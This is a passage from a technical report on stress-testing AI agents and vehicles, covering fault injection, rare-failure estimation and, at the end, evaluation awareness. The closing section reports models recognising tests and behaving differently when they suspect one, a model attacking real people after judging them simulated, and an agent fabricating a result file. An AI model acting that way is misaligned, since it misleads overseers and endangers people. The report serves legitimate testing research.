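The first three types are silent errors in the content of a result, and together they make up 19.1% of the profile. The profile is 91.3% permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Permanent explicit errors account for 65.6% of it.

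To check the labels, two senior researchers independently classified 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence). The sample contained five threads from each combination of labels, or all of them if there were fewer than five. This ensures some coverage of rare combinations but leaves the common ones almost unchecked. The sample included only five of the 9,075 threads about permanent explicit errors and five of the 42,411 that GPT-4o had classified as not describing a failure. If one in ten of those 42,411 did describe a failure, the profile would be missing about 4,200 failures, and a random sample of five would contain none of them 59% of the time.

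### What the faults did to the agents

Iannillo and colleagues then tested agents on 25 tasks, each of which used the tools of one server. They paired each of two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three agent frameworks. Each pairing ran every task three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored how well the agent completed the task.

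The average score fell by 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 with the injector inactive to 3.23 with faults. Runs that did not finish scored zero, but they account for little of the drop. Only 30 of the 450 runs with faults failed to finish, and the score still fell by 57% among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults.

The experiment found no advantage for the larger model in tolerating faults, but it cannot rule out a substantial one. The estimated difference between the models in the share of their normal score that they kept was −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −39 to 37. That interval is very wide, given that the agents kept about 40% of their score on average. The larger model also finished fewer of the runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults.

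The 60% drop mostly measures the effect of losing all tools. MCP-Injector draws an entry from the profile at the first tool call, and if the entry is permanent, the fault affects every later call to every tool. The score then depends heavily on whether the model can answer from memory. It fell by only 19% on a unit-conversion task but by 97% on one that needed live data about games. In one run, the agent converted the units without calling a tool, so no fault occurred, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In another, the agent told the user it could not search the map and offered to try something else. It scored zero on every measure, although an honest report is arguably the best response to a tool that never works.

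An injected fault can also be broader than the reported fault it represents. Suppose someone reports that a calendar server rejects dates in the European format. The fault is permanent because it will recur until someone fixes the server, but it affects only some requests to one tool. In the experiment, a permanent explicit error disables every tool. The profile can therefore match the frequency of reports and still exaggerate the consequences of the reported faults.

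### What a mix of reports leaves out

People are more likely to report faults that last, because someone whose search fails once usually tries again and writes nothing. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their profile as a stress test, not an estimate of normal conditions. This bias could have a large effect. If a permanent fault were 100 times as likely as a transient one to lead to a thread, the 104 transient threads would correspond to 10,400 faults on the same scale as the 12,616 permanent ones, and transient faults would make up 43% of the total instead of 0.75%.

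In a study of 18 NASA missions, 61.4% of 520 software faults were of a kind that developers can reliably reproduce. The researchers consider this in line with their profile, but it is well below 91.3%. The 61.4% is also a share of distinct bugs, and a bug that is easy to reproduce may rarely occur in use.

A more basic limit is that reports don't show how often faults occur per call. A bug that spoils ten calls a day and one that spoils 10,000 can each lead to a single thread. The profile therefore shows how likely a fault is to be of a certain type, but not how likely a call is to hit a fault, and performance in use depends on both. If 1% of tasks met faults as severe as those in the experiment, the average score would fall from 8.08 to 8.03. If 20% did, it would fall to 7.11.

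The mix of faults that occurred in the experiment also differed from the profile. Permanent incorrect output had 12.5% of the weight but accounted for 28.9% of the faults. Agents kept calling tools that seemed to work, so runs with permanent incorrect output averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors. The injector also happened to draw incorrect output more often than expected. Intermittent faults hardly occurred, because each call had at most a 10% chance of triggering one and half of the runs with faults made no more than two calls. Testers who want realistic frequencies therefore have to decide whether to match the share of runs, calls or individual faults.

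Iannillo and colleagues set several values by hand because the threads did not contain them. They chose a delay of 30 seconds because it is half the connection's time limit. They also chose how long an intermittent fault stays active and how many words to corrupt. Replacing a third of the words at random is unlikely to resemble the output of a real bug. The injector also can't truncate a result or leave part of it out. This is a serious omission because truncated but plausible data caused the most fabrication in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues.

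An attacker would not choose most of these faults either. The researchers exclude attackers from their tests, but they warn that someone who already controls the connection between an agent and its tools could use the same operations. Such an attacker would gain much more by changing only the account number on an invoice than by scrambling a third of it.

### Counting calls as well as faults

To estimate a rate, a tester needs to know how many calls succeeded. Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, obtained such rates for ordinary software. Their tool, PHOEBE, monitors a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to read a file. For each type of call and each error code, it calculates

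error rate = calls that returned this error / all calls of this type

The researchers monitored an email server for 24 hours while it handled real messages. The call that accepts new connections returned a "try again" error 370 times, or 1.73% of the time. Another call, futex, which lets one part of a program wait for another, timed out 73 million times, or 48.9% of the time. These timeouts are part of how the program waits, and the server delivered 1,910 of 1,911 test emails correctly during a day of normal operation.

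PHOEBE injects errors it has observed, but makes them more frequent so that developers don't have to wait for rare ones. In the experiments, it raised rare errors to a rate of 5%, set fluctuating errors to roughly the highest rate observed, and increased steady ones by a fifth. One rare futex error had occurred 126 times in about 150 million calls. At a rate of 5%, about 60,000 times higher, it crashed the server in a third of the checks. The error has a realistic form, so developers have good reason to handle it better, but the experiment doesn't show how often the server would crash in normal use.

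Zhang, Morin and colleagues also tried random error codes, at a rate of 50%. These caused no crash on futex, because the random choice missed both of the codes that occur naturally and crash the server. Random codes on the call that accepts connections left the server unable to work even after the injection stopped. The researchers treat such results as false alarms because they consider those codes unlikely to occur. That judgment may be premature, because a code that never appears in 21,000 calls could still have a true rate as high as about 0.014%, with 95% confidence. This bound also assumes that the day was typical. A disk that fills up once a year, for example, would probably not do so during the 24 hours of monitoring.

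Comparable figures for language-model agents are harder to find. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, reports errors in 11.0% of agents' terminal commands, 5.2% of their searches of US company filings and 0.3% of their file operations. Many of these errors were the agents' own, so the rates do not measure how often the tools failed. Two common Python mistakes in agent-written scripts caused nearly half of the failed terminal commands. The overall error rate ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a rate measured with one model may be wrong for another. The figures also omit silent faults, because the benchmark counts only calls whose output indicated an error.

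*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) replays commands from recorded production sessions to find out how often the software between an agent and the operating system alters them. The researchers selected 11,982 calls from 199 sessions for features that put them at risk, such as a length of at least 1,000 characters, so a rate among these calls would be too high for commands in general. Even with good logs, a tester still has to check which calls the total includes.

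Incident records help with large outages, but they need to be interpreted with similar care. Yu and colleagues cite 173 ChatGPT outages in 2023, nearly one every two days. To work out what share of requests failed, a tester would also need to know how long each outage lasted, what proportion of users it affected and how much traffic there was at the time.

The booking agent's developers could collect most of this themselves. They would log every tool call, including successful ones, at the boundary where the test wrapper will later sit, because automatic retries may make a fault visible on only one side of it. Suppose three months of logs contain 200,000 payment requests, of which 400 timed out, and the provider's ledger shows that 60 of those 400 went through. The rate of lost replies is then 60 / 200,000 = 0.03%, and the rate of timeouts without a charge is 340 / 200,000 = 0.17%. Both kinds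 of timeout look the same to the agent, so the developers need the ledger to separate the two rates.

Silent faults require an audit, because the log doesn't flag them. The developers could compare 1,000 randomly chosen fares with the airlines' own records. If four are wrong, the estimated rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 1.0%. They should also save the four wrong results, since real examples are better models for a fault-injection script than randomly altered words.

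The developers also need to log the time of each call. If the 60 lost replies were independent, the true rate would probably be between 0.023% and 0.039%. But if they all came from three outages of similar size, the developers have observed three events, and the plausible range widens to between about 0.006% and 0.09%. The times also let the developers replay each outage as a whole, including the other calls that failed.

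## Keeping learned adversaries realistic and turning their finds into failure rates

The booking agent's developers can measure how often real faults occur, but a learned adversary won't reflect those rates unless its training includes them. If it is rewarded only for failures, it tends to produce whatever inputs cause them most easily, including inputs that never occur in use. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from simulated city traffic, where adversaries rewarded only for creating danger may produce head-on or tail-to-tail collisions. Human drivers would hardly ever cause these, so fixing such failures does little for safety on real roads.

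Testers can restrict the adversary in several ways, each with its own assumption:

| Restriction | Effect on the adversary | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget | It may do anything within a fixed limit | The limit separates possible inputs from impossible ones |
| Likelihood term in the reward | Rare disturbances cost it points | The probability model is right, even for rare events |
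| Learned naturalness reward | Behaviour unlike the recordings costs it points | The recordings include the dangerous behaviour that matters |
| Generator built from real data | It may depart from the data only at critical moments | The data give the right frequencies, and the tester can recognise critical moments |

### Budgets and naturalness rewards

On a power grid, the budget could be the control room's check for bad data, which compares readings with one another. If meters show 100 megawatts flowing into a substation and 110 flowing out, the check raises an alarm, so the adversary may change readings only in combinations that still add up. This suits a test against an intruder who wants to stay hidden, but it is a poor model of accidents because a broken meter can report anything. A budget also treats all the changes it allows alike, whether they happen daily or never.

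*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) puts the limit on the adversary's overall mix of manoeuvres, which may differ from a model of ordinary traffic only by a set amount. In practice its system, ADV-0, replaces the limit with a penalty. The ideal adversary then chooses each manoeuvre y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(−J(y) / τ)

Here p(y) is the manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic, J(y) is the tested car's score against it, and τ (tau) sets how closely the adversary must follow the traffic model, with larger values keeping it closer. Suppose that in ordinary traffic another car stays in its lane 99% of the time, which gives the tested car a score of 10, and cuts in 1% of the time, which gives it 0. The adversary then cuts in 2.7% of the time with τ = 10, 60% of the time with τ = 2, and almost always with τ = 1. It never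 makes a manoeuvre that has zero probability in the traffic model, whatever the value of τ. No data determine the right value of τ, so the tester still has to decide how unusual the traffic may become.

Adaptive stress testing, which uses the second restriction in the table, needs an explicit probability model. Hao and colleagues instead learn what is natural from recordings of highway and city traffic. They use generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network drives simulated cars and a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recordings. As both improve, the first network drives more like a human. They then use the resulting model to score how natural each of the adversary's actions is, and add that score to the reward for creating danger.

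Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them may rate a drunk driver's swerve as unnatural even though such swerves happen. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) therefore trains its generator on crash data. In 1,000 simulated runs on a one-way road, the generator produced collisions at rates of 7.9% to 20%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for a baseline. *Dynasto* (2026) instead builds a written definition of a valid failure into the adversary's reward.

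These methods make the failures more believable, but they don't give a failure rate. A naturalness score measures whether an action looks human, not how often people do it. If a generator causes collisions in 20% of runs, that isn't a real-world collision rate, because the generator was tuned to cause collisions.

### Importance weighting

To estimate the real failure rate, the tester has to correct for how often the test injects faults. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 real bookings, but the tester injects it in half of 200 test runs. Of the 100 runs with the fault, 40 fail, and none of the others do. The raw failure rate is 40 / 200 = 20%, which is far too high because the fault is 500 times as frequent in the test as in real use.

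Importance weighting multiplies each failure by the probability of its conditions in real use, p(x), divided by their probability in the test, q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1 / number of runs) × Σ p(x) / q(x), summed over the failed runs

Each failure in the example has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 40 × 0.002 / 200 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. Multiplying the fault's real frequency by the 40% of faulted runs that fail gives the same result, but the formula also works when an adversary varies many things at once.

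The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions of the test, if every condition that can cause a real failure has some chance of appearing in the test. If a tester never truncates a flight list, for example, the estimate leaves out all failures from truncated lists.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often the fault really occurs. If its real frequency is 1 in 1,000 and 40 of 100 faulted runs fail, chance alone puts the estimated failure rate between about 3 and 5 in 10,000. But if the real frequency could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the estimate ranges from 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 1,000, and more test runs would not narrow that range. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a driving simulator, describes crash rates from predefined scenarios as unreliable for the same reason.

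A few large weights can also dominate the result. Runs without the fault have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998, because they are underrepresented in the test. If just one of them had failed, the estimate would have risen from 0.04% to about 1.04%, and that single failure would have counted for 25 times as much as the other 40 together. Testers can check for this with the effective number of failures:

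(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 40 failures with a weight of 0.002 each and one with a weight of 1.998, the effective sample size is about 1.1, so the 41 failures give little more information than one would. The original result of 4 in 10,000 covers only failures that involve the fault. If 100 runs without the fault produce no failures, the failure rate in ordinary bookings could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

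### Adversarial traffic with realistic frequencies

Researchers have developed this approach furthest in driving, because crashes are so rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any one moment between one in a billion and one in a million, so even enormous datasets give noisy estimates. Raising the danger and weighting the results to compensate becomes unreliable when many manoeuvres are altered, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the altered manoeuvres, and a drive involves hundreds of manoeuvres by other cars. If each altered manoeuvre multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, the total factor is 1.8 after six of them but about 6 × 10¹⁵ after 381, and a handful of runs would then determine the whole estimate.

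Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering very few manoeuvres. They first built a model of ordinary highway traffic from recordings made by instrumented cars in Michigan. For each situation, the model gives the probability that a human driver would change lanes or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration. The test then repeats these steps every simulated second:

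1. For every manoeuvre open to each nearby car, look up its probability in the traffic model.
2. Estimate the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash with the tested car. The tested car's software is a black box, so a simpler driving model stands in for it here.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's criticality.
4. If every manoeuvre has a criticality of zero, let all the cars drive normally.
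5. Otherwise, pick the car with the highest total criticality, draw its manoeuvre from an altered distribution, and record the weight. All the other cars still drive normally.

The altered distribution mixes normal driving with dangerous driving:

q(u) = ε × p(u) + (1 − ε) × criticality(u) / total criticality of that car

Suppose the car ahead in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in, and this is its only dangerous manoeuvre. With ε = 0.5, its probability of cutting in during the test is 0.5005, and the weight is again about 0.002. As long as ε is above zero, anything that can happen in normal traffic can also happen in the test.

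For the two simulated cars that Feng and colleagues tested, the method altered only 1.5% and 1.7% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. They ran tests of 400 metres each until the 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimated crash rate:

| Tested car | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
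| Driver trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |

The speed-up is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of three values of ε, the rule-based driver needed between 114,000 and 185,000 tests on average, and the trained driver between 2,270 and 9,400. Whatever the speed-up, weighting was essential, because the trained driver crashed in 4.6% of tests in altered traffic, almost 300,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those in ordinary traffic within the precision of the test.

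### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method uses a fixed formula to set how often the critical car misbehaves. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaces the formula with a neural network.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because it credits or blames every action in a run for how the run ended. If a crash follows 500 manoeuvres of which three mattered, the other 497 get the same credit as those three. Over many runs the errors cancel out, but they add so much noise that the network may never learn.

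Dense reinforcement learning removes uncritical moments from the training data, meaning those in which nothing the surrounding cars could do would change the expected outcome. In practice, Feng and colleagues keep only the moments when a crash is possible within a short time, such as one second. They join these moments together, so that the final outcome passes directly from each critical moment to the one before it. They discard runs with no critical moment.

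Deleting uncritical moments provably leaves the average training signal unchanged and can't increase its variance. Under an assumption that holds mainly early in training, the variance falls in proportion to the share of moments kept. In a trial where the network earned 20 points for each crash, the method discarded 80.5% of runs and 99.3% of time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm made no progress.

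Measuring a crash rate requires a different reward for the network. A run without a crash scores zero. A run with a crash loses points in proportion to the product of two weights, one calculated for the network being trained and one for the policy that collected the data. A large weight means that the network produces that crash too rarely compared with normal traffic, so the penalty pushes the network to produce it more often. The network is thus trained to produce crashes only as a way to make the estimate precise.

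A network that collects its own training data can also avoid this reward's penalty by never producing the difficult crashes. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data, it caused more and more crashes during training, yet the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. The number of crashes an adversary causes is therefore a poor guide to how well it measures risk. Feng and colleagues instead collected the data with a separate, fixed policy that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

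The headline speed-up reported in *Nature* was 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the two ends of that range come from different experiments. In simulated highway traffic based on recordings, the method needed about 940 to 2,300 times fewer tests than testing with ordinary traffic, and at a simulated German roundabout it needed about 2,400 times fewer. These figures exclude the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

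The 100,000-fold figure comes from the field test. A real Lincoln sedan, running the open-source driving software Autoware, drove on two otherwise empty test tracks in Michigan while a simulator supplied virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic. The field test shows that the method works with a physical car, but the crash rates apply only to simplified traffic. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic models because the full ones would have needed around 10,000 laps. The car received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the test did not cover its cameras or laser scanners.

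### When the stand-in or the traffic model is wrong

Some of the same researchers have since found problems with both models these tests depend on. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that the 2021 method can underestimate the crash rate if the stand-in handles a situation safely and the tested car doesn't. At a critical moment, a manoeuvre that would be harmless to the stand-in gets only ε times its normal probability. With ε = 0.1, a crash that needs three such manoeuvres in a row is 1,000 times rarer in the test than on the road. The estimate is still right on average across many campaigns, but most campaigns would miss the crash and give too low a rate, while a few would catch it once, with a weight of 1,000, and give too high a rate.

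Yang and colleagues address this by using several stand-ins and adjusting the mix as results from the real component come in. In simulated overtaking, this needed fewer tests than the 2021 method. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the weighted test results to estimate the stand-in's error, including missed failures and false alarms. That helps, but the estimate leaves out any failure that never turns up in the tests.

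The traffic model may be wrong about rare events too. In both earlier papers, Feng and colleagues assumed that a simulation built from recorded driving would represent a car's safety in the real world. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) concede that such a simulation may get the frequency of dangerous events wrong, because the recordings contain so few. They add human error by giving every simulated driver, at each step, a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors over several rounds until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

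*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the calibrated simulation, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Calibration was meant to produce this close agreement, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically just before a crash.

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, a recent version of the software from the field test, in about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. The true ratio may be smaller, since the simulation counts impacts below 5 mph, which people often don't report. The tests again bypassed the car's perception, so mistakes in recognising other vehicles could add to the rate.

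Importance weighting was hardly necessary at one crash per 332 miles. Thirty crashes are enough for a 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimate, and ordinary simulated traffic would have produced them in about 10,000 miles. The method becomes useful for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need about 10 million miles to produce thirty crashes.

The failures were useful whatever their exact rate. In one, the car replanned its path around a vehicle edging into a small roundabout and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a list of standard scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it.

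### Opponents without a stable frequency

None of this works for prompt injection. A tester can calculate q(x), the probability that a trained attacker writes a particular hotel review, but there is no fixed p(x) to divide by it, because real attackers change their messages in response to the agent's defences.

Something similar happens inside ADV-0, where the driver and the adversary train in turn. As the driver improves, its remaining failures move to situations that were rarer in the original traffic model, and the adversary has to follow them there. The training aims to make the driver's worst result as good as possible:

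maximise over drivers ( minimum over permitted adversaries of the driver's average score )

A tester can report the inner part of this expression, which is the worst result found within a stated budget. For the booking agent, that might be the attack success rate when the attacker controls one hotel review, then five reviews, then an email that appears to come from the airline. The tester can calculate these rates without knowing p(x). But each rate depends on the search used to find attacks, so the true worst case may be worse.

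Testers can also estimate what an attack costs. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 300 tries on average, and each try costs a fraudster 2 euros in new accounts and blocked cards. A success then costs about 600 euros. If it brings in 180 euros, the fraudster loses money, but if the same message then works on ten customers, it brings in 1,800 euros. The cost estimate is therefore more useful if the tester also checks whether the attack can be reused.

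Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024), in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, ask how aggressively another car can drive before the tested car crashes. Their adversary drives in front of the tested car and earns points for getting close to it, but loses points for a crash. They tried this on two versions of a simple driving model, with minimum gaps of 10 and 20 metres. The adversaries trained against the more cautious 20-metre version braked harder, and neither version crashed in the final tests. This ranks the two versions without a crash rate, but only in an easy case where the answer was already known. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* instead puts scenarios on a difficulty scale and shows results at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so a tester could report the highest level that a car handles safely.

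Zhu and colleagues warn against using the time an adversary trains before causing its first crash as a measure. That time varies by chance between training runs, and the first crash may come from a much harder scenario for one car than for another.

### From a cheap simulator to a faithful one

Estimating a failure rate or finding a worst case may take thousands of runs, and realistic simulators are slow. Testers can search in a faster, less realistic simulator first and then check the results in a realistic one. A failure found in the faster simulator may be spurious, or it may need small changes before it occurs in the realistic one.

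*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) handles both problems by working backwards from the crash. The method starts the high-fidelity simulator ten steps before the end of the failed run and trains an adversary to cause a crash from there. Each time the adversary succeeds, the method moves the start four steps closer to the beginning of the run. The adversary can depart from the original run at any point. If five consecutive starting points produce no crash, the method rejects the failure as spurious, often after only short runs.

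They tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a crash when the adversary kept what it had learned in the cheap simulator:

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Faithful steps afterwards | Faithful steps without a cheap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
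| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |

The number of steps in the faithful simulator fell to between 6% and 34% of the original. An adversary that started afresh in that simulator, with only the failed run to guide it, needed 28% to 44%. The total number of steps rose in the last two cases, so the method saves time only if steps in the faster simulator are quick enough. In the last row, a faster-simulator step must take less than about 38% of the time of a faithful one. Koren and colleagues give one figure per condition, so part of the difference may be chance.

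This procedure can only confirm failures that have some counterpart in the simulator. To estimate a failure rate, the tester also has to check runs that passed there. Suppose the booking agent's developers draw 10,000 bookings from real use and run them with simulated airlines, and 200 fail. They repeat all 200 in the airlines' own test systems, where 120 fail again. They also repeat a random 490 of the 9,800 bookings that passed, and 3 of those fail. Each of the 3 represents 20 bookings, so the estimated total is 120 + 3 × 20 = 180 failures, or 1.8%. By this estimate, a third of the failures had passed in the simulator, although that share is very uncertain because it is based on only 3 observed cases.

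*Sim2Val* (2025) combines the two kinds of result more efficiently. It uses the correlation between a cheap test and a real test of the same situation to get a more precise estimate from a limited number of real tests. The analysis assumes that both sets of tests are random samples from real use. The paper acknowledges that test collections often favour interesting or dangerous situations, and suggests treating that selection as a form of importance sampling. The developers would then need to know how likely each situation was to enter the collection, which they can record only if they plan for it before choosing the tests.

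## When the tested model notices that the test is artificial

A stress test of a language model can mislead even if it contains the right faults at the right frequencies. The model responds to everything it reads, so its behaviour may depend on how the test presents a fault, how the simulated customer writes, or whether anything suggests the situation is artificial.

### The same error, delivered differently

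When the airline's hold service is overloaded, the error may reach the booking agent in the tool's reply or be restated in a note from the software around the agent. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, measured how much this difference matters for 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They first gave six models 60 invented scenarios, each with three kinds of error. The correct response was to retry after a temporary error, correct the request after an error that named a wrong value, and stop and tell the user when a permission was missing. The models ran without random sampling, so chance in word choice did not affect the comparisons.

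When the error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the six models retried after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never retried. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and restated the error next to the user's request, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

That arrangement had a serious side effect in Llama models, which no longer stopped when they should have. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, from a later experiment, show how much the position of the message matters:

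| What the model received | Stopped after an error it could not fix |
|---|---|
| The tool's reply, unchanged | 95% |
| Failed call deleted, error and advice to stop added to the user's request | 2% |
| Failed call kept, same error and advice in a new user message | 100% |

A smaller Llama model kept calling tools in all 60 cases even when the advice was "Do not call any tool again."

The way an error was delivered also affected results on whole tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, keeping the failed call and adding a new message raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The same change made no measurable difference on another benchmark. In a small coding test where a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the added message. Without the message, one model invented a result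 file in 33% of its runs and another in 50%.

Anyone writing an error message into a script should therefore copy a real one from the same boundary, including its wording, its error flag and its place in the conversation. Sethi and colleagues' results with Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that the flag alone can change how honestly a model replies. The script should also keep any advice that the deployed software adds. For example, one of Google's agent plugins adds an instruction to reflect when a tool fails. A test that omits this advice will probably underestimate recovery, while one that includes a helpful hint the real server never sends would overestimate it.

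Hints can also be dangerous. When a temporary error occurred, Woo and colleagues told the model that a retry should succeed. This was safe because their controlled experiments used read-only tools. If a payment went through but the reply was lost, the same hint would make a second charge more likely.

### Suspecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Testers need different evidence for each of three claims about this:

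| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell tests from real use | It classifies transcripts correctly, or its internal activity differs between them | It may make the distinction only when someone asks |
| The model says that it suspects a test | Its reasoning or replies mention one | Silent suspicion goes uncounted |
| The model behaves differently because of it | Its behaviour changes when only the signs of a test change | Removing only those signs is difficult |

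There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often identified their purpose. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts in a fresh conversation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, explained most of its judgements.

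*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In each, a simple classifier trained on this activity separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Such scores can reflect the subject of a conversation as well as its artificiality. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures recognition with 413 test transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. Agents are at work in 98 of the test transcripts and 145 of the deployment transcripts, and the rest are chats. Labeling every chat a test and every agent transcript deployment would be right 62% of the time without detecting anything artificial. It is more informative to compare test and deployment transcripts separately for chats and for agents.

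Models say they suspect a test much less often than they correctly distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues found such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found an even larger gap for GPT-5.5. It rarely mentioned a test, but when shown a test transcript and a real one, it identified the real one about 99% of the time. They treat spontaneous statements as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound.

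In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being evaluated, and even that conclusion would not show that it behaved differently.

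Counts of such statements can also change for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Similarly, *Beam Model Technical Report* says that more such comments are expected in jailbreak tests because the model sometimes points out that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may be the right response to a real attacker.

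### Does suspicion change the result?

If *a* is the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, then

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when it believes this) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it does not)

With a = 0.96, an agent that pays twice in 1% of runs when it believes it is in a test and in 5% otherwise would score about 1.2%, even though customers would experience a rate close to 5%. If the belief did not change the agent's behaviour, the test would be accurate even at a = 0.96. The test's error therefore depends on both how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

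Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it. Test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. The objection seems right, since the choice might be to act more carefully or only to mention the test.

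Suspecting that a test is simulated can also make a model more reckless. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

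A tester can measure the effect directly by running two versions of a scenario that differ only in how many signs of a test they contain. For example, one version calls the airline "TestAir" and uses round numbers for every fare, while the other uses names and fares from real bookings. If the agent pays for a booking twice in 10 of 100 runs of the first version and 25 of 100 runs of the second, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This measures only the effect of the signs the tester changed, and the realistic version may contain others that the tester missed.

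### Simulated users make the task easier

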